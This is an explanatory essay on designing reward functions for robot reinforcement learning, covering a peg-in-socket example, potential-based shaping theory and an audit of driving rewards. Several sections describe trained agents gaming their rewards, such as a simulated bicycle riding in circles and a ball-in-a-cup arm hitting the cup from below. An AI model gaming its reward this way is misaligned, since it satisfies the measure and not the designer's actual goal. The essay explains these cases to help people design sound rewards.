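# Designing rewards for new robot tasks: limiting the designer's assumptions while keeping the task learnable

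## What a reward tells a robot, and where assumptions enter

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A computer program tries an action, gets back a number called the reward, and over many tries adjusts itself to increase the total. In chess, the rules of the game supply the reward, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Robot tasks have no built-in reward, so an engineer who wants an arm to plug in a cable has to write the rule that turns what the arm does into a number. Whether the arm learns anything and what it ends up doing both depend on that rule.

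Even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), and still run into reward hacking, where the robot earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Much of the difficulty in reward design comes from a conflict between limiting the designer's assumptions and keeping the task learnable. A reward given only for success specifies the goal and leaves the method open, but a robot moving at random may never earn it. Rewarding partial progress as well gives the robot something to learn from at the start, but the designer must decide what counts as progress and may decide wrongly.

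### One arm, one peg

Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has a metal peg and a socket on the table in front of it. The socket is an upright tube 3 cm deep. The arm must pick up the peg and push it to the bottom of the socket.

The state is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the peg, and whether the fingers hold it. An action is what the robot does at that moment, for instance a small change in the target angle of each joint. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose actions from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the peg goes in or time runs out, say after 15 seconds, and then somebody puts the peg back and the next episode begins. A robot that acts 25 times a second makes 375 decisions in 15 seconds.

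Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 decisions (4 seconds) adds 0.37 to the return, and one that arrives after 200 decisions adds 0.13. A quick success therefore earns a higher return than a slow one, so setting γ below 1 favours speed, perhaps without the designer noticing. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) point out that the choice of γ often changes which kind of behaviour is best, and that a low value produces short-sighted policies.

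The task metric is the measure by which people would judge the arm's finished behaviour, whether or not training uses it. For the peg, it might be the share of 100 attempts that end with the peg fully in and neither part scratched. The reward is a number that a computer has to calculate many times a second from whatever it can measure. Some designers keep the two as close as they can. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), the reward for most tasks is the same success test that the researchers use to score the robot, such as raising a cup to a height of 20 cm, plus small penalties for fast joint movements and abrupt actions. Even so, the test for screwing in a lightbulb is whether the bulb has turned more than one full revolution, while a householder would check whether the light comes on.

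### Two rewards for the peg

A sparse reward pays only at rare events. For the peg it could be:

r = 1 if the peg is within 1 mm of its seated position, and 0 otherwise.

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this form, with the same one-millimetre tolerance, to train one policy for 20 assembly tasks in simulation. The designer of such a test assumes that a millimetre is close enough, that the position reading is right, and that nothing else about the outcome matters, since a scratched peg gets the same reward as a clean one. The designer assumes nothing about the route, so the arm may push the peg across the table, drop it and pick it up by the other end, or tap it in.

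A dense reward gives graded feedback at most time steps. One version for the peg is:

r = 1 − tanh(d / 5 cm)

Here d is the distance from the peg's tip to the bottom of the socket. The function tanh maps any distance to a value between 0 and 1, so the reward is 1 at the goal and approaches 0 far from it. *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a term of this form that also includes the peg's angle, and adds sparse bonuses for alignment and insertion.

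The designer now assumes much more, starting with the idea that a shorter straight-line distance to the goal is better wherever the peg is. The designer has also chosen a scale of 5 cm. At 20 cm the reward is under 0.001, so the peg should start nearby. Grasping the peg earns no reward by itself, so many designers would add a term for moving the gripper to the peg, which adds another assumption about how to do the task.

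Straight-line distance to the goal is a good guide in open air but misleading next to the socket. Suppose the tip of the peg rests on the table against the outside of the tube, 1 cm from the goal through the wall, where the reward is 0.80 per step. The only way in is up over the rim, and on that path the reward drops to about 0.45 before it rises again. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) had this problem in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*. In their first experiments, they rewarded a simulated arm for closeness to the goal, and a standard learning algorithm soon got stuck at the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening. They then wrote a two-phase reward, first for getting the plug to the opening and then for getting it down the hole, and warned that the weights needed very careful tuning.

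A distance reward does more harm when the parts fit together tightly. In *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020), a handwritten distance reward worked satisfactorily on a peg-in-hole task but much worse on a USB connector, where the fit is tighter and the angle has to be right. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), which also tested USB insertion, plain reinforcement learning made more progress early on with the shaped reward but ended up substantially better with the sparse one. Kober and colleagues made the general point in 2013 that a designer trades the simplicity of the reward against the simplicity of the learning problem.

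### The wait for a first reward

The problem with the sparse reward is that an untrained arm may almost never earn it. Suppose an arm moving at random grasps the peg in 1 episode out of 50, carries it over the socket in 1 out of 50 of those, and then aligns and inserts it in 1 out of 40 of those. It would earn the reward about once in 100,000 episodes.

At 15 seconds an episode, one real robot working day and night would take an average of 100,000 episodes, or about 17 days, to earn its first reward. There is a 37% chance that it would still have no success by then. The 17 days exclude the time needed to put the peg back and make repairs. Until the first success, the robot learns nothing about the task. Kober and colleagues explain that a learner has to see the reward vary, because it can't tell which attempts were better if they all earn the same. They thought it unlikely that some robots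 rewarded only for success would succeed even once in their working lives.

In simulation, 4,096 arms practising side by side gather the same 1.5 million seconds of experience in about 6 minutes of simulated time. The real time this takes depends on the computer. Zhang and colleagues run about 4,000 arms on each graphics processor, up to about 256,000 in all, and allow 15 seconds for an assembly. With 256,000 arms, the first 15 seconds would already bring two or three successes.

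Running robots in parallel shortens the wait for a first success, but at one success in ten billion episodes, 4,096 arms would still need more than a year of simulated time. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) rewarded a simulated arm only for putting an object on one particular shelf out of four, two of which were behind latched doors. PPO, a standard algorithm, never received the reward in a billion frames of training. But their own method, which stores the situations it has reached and goes back to explore from them, found ways to put the object on every shelf, and the policies they trained from those discoveries succeeded in 99% of trials.

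### Where the designer's beliefs get in

To shorten this wait, designers give the robot help, which can include assumptions about how to do the task. If training passes such an assumption on to the robot's behaviour, the assumption is an encoded bias. It can enter through which behaviour the reward scores highest, which behaviour the robot happens to learn, or which situations and examples the robot practises on.

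Under the dense reward, ignoring discounting, an arm that leaves the peg leaning against the outside of the tube for the remaining 375 steps collects 375 × 0.80 = 300. An arm that spends 3 seconds (75 steps) moving the peg over the rim, at an average of 0.6 a step, and then rests at the bottom for the other 300 steps collects 45 + 300 = 345. Insertion still scores best, so the designer's straight-line assumption has not changed the goal. But an algorithm that improves by small changes may never try the whole detour, because every small lift of the peg lowers the reward. This is bias in the search, where learning drifts away from the best behaviour even though that behaviour has not changed.

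If the episode instead ends as soon as the peg is in, with a bonus of 10, the arm that inserts the peg collects 45 + 10 = 55, while the arm that leans on the wall still collects 300. Leaning now beats inserting, a bias in the optimum that better exploration cannot fix. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step before success corrects it, giving −20 for inserting and −75 for leaning, because delay now lowers the total. Discounting can also bias the optimum. In the version where the episode always runs its full length, γ = 0.99 makes leaning win by 78.2 to 76.5, because the arm gets 0.80 immediately by leaning but the full 1 only after 3 seconds by inserting. Such mistakes are easy to make, which is a good reason for interest in potential-based shaping, a way of rewarding progress that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

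The designer can also leave the reward alone and change the reset distribution, which is the set of situations where training episodes start and how often each is used. If some episodes start with the peg halfway down the socket, a little random pushing completes the task and earns the sparse reward within seconds, and learning can work backwards from there. In principle, the choice of starts does not change which action is best in a given situation, but it strongly affects which situations the robot encounters. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure in long manipulation tasks to narrow experience: training revisits the same few situations, so extra computing power helps little. Choosing the starts still builds in an assumption about which situations matter, but it is a weaker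 assumption than a distance term because it need not prescribe any order of steps.

Demonstrations work in a similar way. Vecerik and colleagues kept a sparse reward, had a person guide an arm by hand through 100 insertions per task, and added the recordings to the memory the algorithm learns from. The demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. The trained policies usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the person had taken, so the demonstrations gave the search a starting point without determining the final behavior. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a simulated robot earned its reward only when all the blocks in a stack were in place. With three blocks, the method that used demonstrations reached 99% success, and a baseline without them reached 0%.

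Fixing a fault in the reward sometimes means giving the robot help elsewhere. Kober and colleagues describe a robot arm learning the children's game of ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings up a ball on a string and catches it. The first reward depended only on how near the ball came to the cup. The robot learned to hit the cup with the ball from below or from the side, which was easier than a catch and still gave a fairly high reward. The second reward was higher the closer the ball was to the middle of the cup as it passed the rim on its way down. This stopped the behaviour, but a robot that never got the ball above the rim now received no reward, so a person first had to move the arm through the motion. The robot's copy of that motion missed the cup by several centimetres, but after about 75 rounds of learning the ball regularly went in. The designers had built into the reward the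 knowledge that the ball must come from above, and used the demonstration to show the robot how to get it there.

### Assumptions worth having

The standard textbook advice is that a reward should convey what the designer wants, not how to get it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give this advice in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, warning that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and still lose the game. The same chapter describes a robot arm that receives +1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty affects how the arm does the task, but smooth motion is also part of what the designer wants if they care about wear on the gearbox.

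The same goes for the peg. Its owner wants it in the socket and undamaged, but the sparse reward has no term for damage. A designer cannot avoid assumptions altogether, and would not want to, so the job is to know which assumptions the reward contains and where they entered.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately build an assumption into the reward. At every step they subtract a control penalty, which grows with the squares of the action, the joint speeds and the motor torques, to favour gentle movements that suit a physical robot. This is a regularisation term, meaning it contains nothing about progress on the task. It still affects which behaviour scores best, so its size needs care. An arm that barely moves incurs almost no penalty and scores about 0. If the penalty is 0.003 a step, a full 375-step attempt at the peg loses about 1.1 in total, which is more than the reward for success, so the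 arm scores higher by leaving the peg on the table.

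## A simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles

Researchers worked out potential-based shaping after several attempts to reward progress had gone wrong. The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. They took the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for small steps towards a complicated trick. In reinforcement learning, a shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to the task's own reward to speed up learning.

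### Why circling paid

Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing part of the task. At each time step, the program receives the angle and turning speed of the handlebars and the bicycle's tilt, tilt speed and tilt acceleration. It then picks one of nine actions, each combining a torque on the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. The reward is −1 when the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step. To solve the task, the program has to keep the bicycle upright for 1,000 seconds, during which it travels 2.8 km. An untrained program soon falls, so even this sparse reward gives it plenty of feedback.

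Riding to a goal is harder to reward. Randløv and Alstrøm used one neural network for balance and another for steering, and placed the goal 1,000 m from the start, with no set path to it (Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, 2024, *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*). A rider that has only just learned to balance would hardly ever reach a goal that far away by chance. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the program for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation, that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

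As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bicycle moves at 2.8 metres a second and earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal, plus 500 points for arriving. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 m around the start, its distance from the goal varies between 970 m and 1,030 m. Each lap takes 67 seconds. The bicycle earns 60 points on the half of the lap that brings it closer to the goal and loses none on the other half, so it can earn another 60 points on every lap.

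| Behaviour | Pay for approach only | Pay for approach, charge for retreat |
|---|---|---|
| One lap | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| 26 laps (about half an hour) | 1,560 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal (about 6 minutes) | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 |

A bigger bonus for arriving would only delay the point at which circling earns more than riding straight to the goal. With a bonus of 5,000 points, that happens after 101 laps, or just under two hours. Discounting favours the straight ride, which collects its points sooner, so circling earns more only if γ is close enough to 1. If the bicycle loses as many points for each metre it moves away from the goal as it earns for each metre it moves closer, no loop produces a net gain, because returning to the starting point undoes all the progress made.

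Rewards for other kinds of partial success can fail in the same way. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a soccer robot whose designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot vibrates next to the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the added reward is for balancing, and the rider circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Such a reward could well produce circles too, but Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal.

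### A shaping reward that leaves the best behaviour alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of the repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is meant to be higher for more promising states. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus a shaping reward:

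F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly wrong one. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, credits a similar result to Porteus in 1975, who called it the transformation method. The notes also give a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With discounting, its shaping rewards add up to:

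[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential between the first and the last cancels, like the sections of a folding telescope, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is:

total shaping reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The robot does not choose its starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change which policy has the highest return.

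The same argument works for a single decision. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Potential-based shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy the robot follows afterwards. A policy that is slightly worse than the best under the shaped reward is therefore worse by the same amount under the original one. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

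The γ in the formula is easy to drop, and Parr notes that people sometimes do. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot shuttles between state A, with potential 0, and state B, with potential 10. Without the γ, the robot gets a reward of 10 for moving to B and a penalty of 10 for moving back. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9.9, and each round trip gains the robot 0.1. With the γ, the reward for moving to B is also 9.9, so the round trip gains nothing. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that, in general, leaving out γ adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. The robot then gets more reward by spending time in states with high potential, which is a smaller version of the bicycle's problem.

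*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn shaping reward. Suppose γ is again 0.99, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the bicycle circles the goal forever at a distance of 1,000 m. It receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points at every step, for a discounted total of 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 points. A bicycle that starts from the same place and reaches the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects exactly 1,000 points of discounted shaping reward, whatever route it takes. The shaping reward therefore doesn't favor circling over arriving, and the task's own reward determines which is better.

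### What the necessity result assumes

Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any shaping reward without the potential-based form leads to a worse policy in some task. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is harmless, but it gives the robot no new guidance.

This second result applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the world responds to the robot's actions. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain that the original proof assumes any action might take the robot from any state to any other, even from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. A designer usually knows more than that. Jenner and colleagues proved the result under the weaker assumption that if a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them, so that in some version of the task the robot can choose between the two. Potential-based shaping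 is therefore still the only safe addition for a designer who knows that the robot moves on a grid but not where the walls are.

For a single task with known rules, other additions can be safe too. Suppose the designer penalises the bicycle for riding more than 50 m behind its starting point. The best route to the goal never goes there, so the penalty only lowers the reward for worse routes, even though it is not potential-based shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The necessity result therefore does not rule out every handwritten distance reward, but a designer who uses one has to check it against the particular task, which can be difficult for a new robot task.

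### The same help from a better first guess

Four years after the theorem, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for a common family of algorithms the shaping reward does nothing that a different starting point would not do. His proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm corrects one entry:

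Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how much the entry changes.

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the potential Φ(s) added to each of its starting estimates for state s. Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, the old state has potential 2 and the new state has potential 5. The task reward is 0, and the shaped learner's table starts at 0 everywhere. The shaped learner receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its entry rises by 1.25, from 0 to 1.25. The other learner's table already contains 2 for the old state and 5 for the new one. Its correction before applying the learning rate is also 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its entry also rises by 1.25, from 2 to 3.25.

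The two entries still differ by 2, the potential of the old state, so the same calculation applies to every later update. Given the same experiences, the two tables therefore always change by the same amounts. The learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on differences between the Q-values within a state. Almost all the usual rules meet this condition, including the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, and its common variant, which sometimes takes a random action instead.

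In these algorithms, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is. The robot gradually corrects the guess through experience, which helps explain why a wrong one does no permanent harm. The equivalence also indicates that a good potential Φ(s) is close to the highest return the robot can achieve from state s. If the two were equal, all the optimal values left to learn would be zero. Parr notes that value iteration, a planning method that recalculates the values in rounds, would then finish in a single round. But a designer who knew those returns would not need learning, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate.

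Ng and colleagues used estimates of this kind as the potentials in their tests. In one test, a robot on a grid lost 1 point per step and had to reach the opposite corner. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the remaining steps by dividing the number of squares still to cross by 0.8, so a position 8 squares from the goal had a potential of −10. In another test, the robot had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected. The designer still has to supply such knowledge, but here it only affects the starting guess.

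Wiewiora advised setting the starting values directly and leaving the rewards alone when a learner stores its values in a table. He warned that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal, while optimistic values keep the time polynomial if actions have predictable results. The argument for shaping rewards is stronger in robotics, where positions and speeds vary continuously and no finite table can list them. Wiewiora thought potential-based shaping might still offer some benefit there, since the potential can be any function of the state, but he left the analysis to later work.

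### Where the episode stops

The proof for endless tasks relied on the final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinking to zero. Robot training usually consists of short episodes, and the robot's actions affect which state each one ends in. If the final states have different potentials, the shaping reward can favour one ending over another.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. From a starting state with potential 0, one action ends the episode at a place worth 0 points, and another ends it at a place worth 100. The designer has mistakenly given the worthless place a potential of 1,000 and the valuable one a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the rewards are:

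- worthless ending: 0 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- valuable ending: 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 109.9

The best policy now goes to the worthless place for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. If both final potentials are 0, the rewards go back to 0 and 100, and the best policy goes to the valuable place.

Grześ concluded that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, even if it ends because time has run out. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. In long episodes, discounting shrinks the error from breaking this rule. After the 375 steps of the peg example, with γ = 0.99, only 2.3% of the final potential would remain. Discounting shrinks the error much less when an episode ends early.

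With the rule in place, shaping no longer favours leaving the peg leaning against the outside of the socket. Suppose the potential is minus the distance in centimetres from the peg's tip to the bottom of the socket, with no discounting. The leaning peg is 1 cm from the bottom, measured through the wall. If the arm leaves it there, it receives nothing until time runs out, when the potential rises from −1 to 0 and adds 1 point. If the arm lifts the peg over the rim, which is about 3 cm from the bottom, it loses 2 points on the way up and gains 3 on the way down. Both behaviours receive 1 point in total from shaping, so the reward for success determines which scores higher. Under the earlier distance reward, leaning scored far higher than inserting the peg when insertion ended the episode.

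The condition on the final potential also explains why a constant penalty can change what the robot should do. For γ below 1, subtracting 1 at every step, whatever the action, is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of 1/(1 − γ). This potential is not zero at the end of an episode, so the penalty lowers the return of long episodes more than that of short ones. In the peg example, that was the intended effect.

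### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the robot learns. Earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential for each state, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The cancellation still works if the robot gives back the same number on leaving a state that it received on entering.

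Suppose a state has potential 5 when the robot arrives, and an update lowers it to 3 before the robot leaves. The next shaping reward must still subtract 5. If the program subtracts the new value, 3, the robot keeps 2 points that have nothing to do with the task. If the update had raised the potential, the robot would have lost points instead. This matters for learned potentials, such as those that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains from images. Wiewiora's equivalence does not directly apply to learned potentials, because his proof adds one fixed potential to the starting table.

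### A harmless potential that misleads the search

Even when all these conditions hold, a bad potential can slow learning. Parr warns that a terrible one can delay convergence and waste exploration, although the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. In the peg example, the shaping total is 1 point for both behaviours, but the arm has to lose 2 points while lifting before it can gain 3 while lowering, so it may still stop trying to lift, as it could under the distance reward. The straight-line assumption still affects the search, though it no longer changes which behaviour is optimal.

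A better potential would measure the distance along the route over the rim instead of straight through the wall. Each lift would then bring a small reward and guide the search in the right direction. But the designer would have to know the route in advance.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a worse case, in a navigation task with lava. One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode, so the potential there must also be 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while a step towards the goal gives at most 0.12. Over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal give the same discounted shaping total, so only the task reward distinguishes them. But a learner that has not yet reached the goal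 has no experience of the reward there, so stepping into the lava looks like the best move unless the task has its own penalty for dying.

Adding a constant to the potential can reverse this signal. If the designer adds 1 everywhere except at the states where an episode ends, stepping into the lava from halfway gives a shaping reward of −0.5 instead of +0.5. The final step into the goal gives about −0.88, which the reward for success has to outweigh. Every policy's total shaping reward drops by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same, but early in training the constant may determine whether a learner that has never reached the goal is drawn to the lava.

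The need for shaping depends on how well the algorithm explores. Weyrer and colleagues report that, about 20 years after the original experiment, other researchers used more advanced algorithms on largely the same bicycle model and trained a single network to stay upright and reach the goal without shaping. Designers still use shaping on harder problems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based reward terms on a humanoid robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*.

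Potential-based shaping lets the designer reward progress without changing which policy is optimal, provided that the next state's potential is multiplied by the discount factor γ and the final potential is zero. It still biases the search, because a shaping reward is meant to steer it. It also leaves any mistakes in the designer's task reward uncorrected.

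## Driving, where no single event counts as success

Potential-based shaping protects a task reward that the designer has already chosen. That choice was fairly easy for the peg and the bicycle, because one event marked success. A car journey also has a destination, but people want to reach it soon, unhurt and without feeling sick, and they want the car to obey the law.

Suppose a designer gives a self-driving car a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else. Crashing then scores the same as staying parked. Setting off has a higher expected reward than either if there is any chance of arriving, even if the car would crash on 99 trips out of 100. The peg's sparse reward works the same way, but a robot that drops a peg can usually try again.

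The designer could instead give a reward of 1 only for trips that end on time, without a crash, a traffic offence or a hard stop. A trip that ends one minute late then scores the same as a fatal collision, and the designer still has to define "late" and "hard stop". Most designers therefore score each concern separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this weighted sum as the typical form.

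### The weights are value judgements

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. These goals conflict. For instance, a penalty for hard braking makes the ride smoother but also discourages emergency stops. The weights on the terms set how much of one goal the car should give up for another, and no measurement of the car can determine the right amount.

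*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for reaching the destination and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also deducts 15 for leaving the road. If a car can avoid a cyclist only by swerving onto an empty verge, these penalties don't favor swerving over hitting the cyclist.

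People also disagree about the right balance. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) switches the car to a different reward when the passenger asks for fast or comfortable driving, but gives pedestrians and other drivers no choice. The nuPlan benchmark, which tests driving software on recorded traffic, weights progress, time to collision, compliance with speed limits, and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. Of these four, human drivers score lowest on compliance with speed limits, because they often speed slightly on purpose.

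In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured how the reward weights affect driving. They trained one simulated driver that takes its reward settings as an input, so they could make it aggressive, normal or cautious without retraining it. Removing the comfort penalty from the normal driver raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode and average speed by 0.84 metres a second. When they instead halved the speed above which the driver pays a penalty, it slowed down by 2.23 metres a second but committed 4.21 more comfort violations per episode, presumably because it braked more often.

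A designer can avoid weights by ranking the goals, so that comfort matters only when choosing between equally safe options. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a rulebook, a version of this ranking that allows some rules to share a rank. The ranking is still a value judgement, but it is easier to read than a list of weights.

### An audit of 19 papers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how researchers had made these choices. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues devoted to autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 papers to study closely and reconstructed their rewards in full, usually by writing to the researchers who wrote them.

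They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four (unsafe shaping, wrong preferences, excessive risk and learnable loopholes) has a fault. The other four (missing terms, redundant terms, tuning by trial and error and incomplete description) only give warnings.

The check for unsafe shaping is whether the reward encourages a way of driving instead of an outcome and, if so, whether the designer has a reason to think this is safe. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, and thought two more arguable. Some rewarded overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 came from the 10 papers they studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the task's own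 reward or came with a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty on fuel use also discourages acceleration, but the owner wants to use less fuel, so the penalty belongs in the task reward if it is weighted correctly. Keeping to the exact centre of a lane is only a habit that usually goes with good driving, but researchers still reward it. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises the car in proportion to its distance from the centre.

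### Crashing, parking and arriving

The check on preferences compares how a reward ranks two trips with how nearly everyone would rank them. Knox and colleagues used a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the 10 rewards, since collisions appeared impossible in the remaining task. Seven of the nine gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher score than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, which they did not want to judge by the standards of real roads.

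The table gives four of the nine, without discounting. The first two fail the check and the last two pass.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving in a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The town-driving reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely. For the crowd task, the audit's appendix lists the score of a crash as −515.71, but that figure leaves out a term for speed. The rest of the appendix's calculation is consistent with a score of −2,342.

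A reward can put the three outcomes in the right order and still favour dangerous driving, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. The intersection reward, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, makes a clear example. It subtracts 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds. The scores are then:

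- arrive safely: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- stay parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

Let p be the probability that the car gets across safely if it sets off. Driving and parking have the same expected score when:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835, so the car can crash on 16.5% of its trips, about one in six, before parking becomes the better choice. Dividing the share of safe trips by the share of crashes gives 0.835 / 0.165 = 5.06 safe trips per crash. The crash adds half a trip, so the car covers 5.56 × 20 metres, or about 110 metres, per crash.

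Under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, a car can crash once every 1.02 km and still be acceptable. According to Knox and colleagues, that is 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes, which implies about 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager. They estimated that figure by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would drive roughly 75,000 km per crash.

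The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor collisions and an intersection is more dangerous per metre than an average road. But the crash rate per kilometre acceptable under the intersection reward is about 18,000 times the drunk teenager's, a difference far too large for either problem to explain.

Raising the crash penalty to reflect acceptable risk can keep the car from learning to drive. To match the sober teenager, the intersection reward would have to favor driving over parking only if the car averaged at least 3.75 million trips per crash. Each safe trip scores 1.8 points more than parking, so the penalty for a crash would have to rise from 10 points to nearly 7 million. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, and with that penalty it would quickly learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well,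 or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Both methods let the designer base the final penalty on acceptable risk and deal with the difficulty of learning separately.

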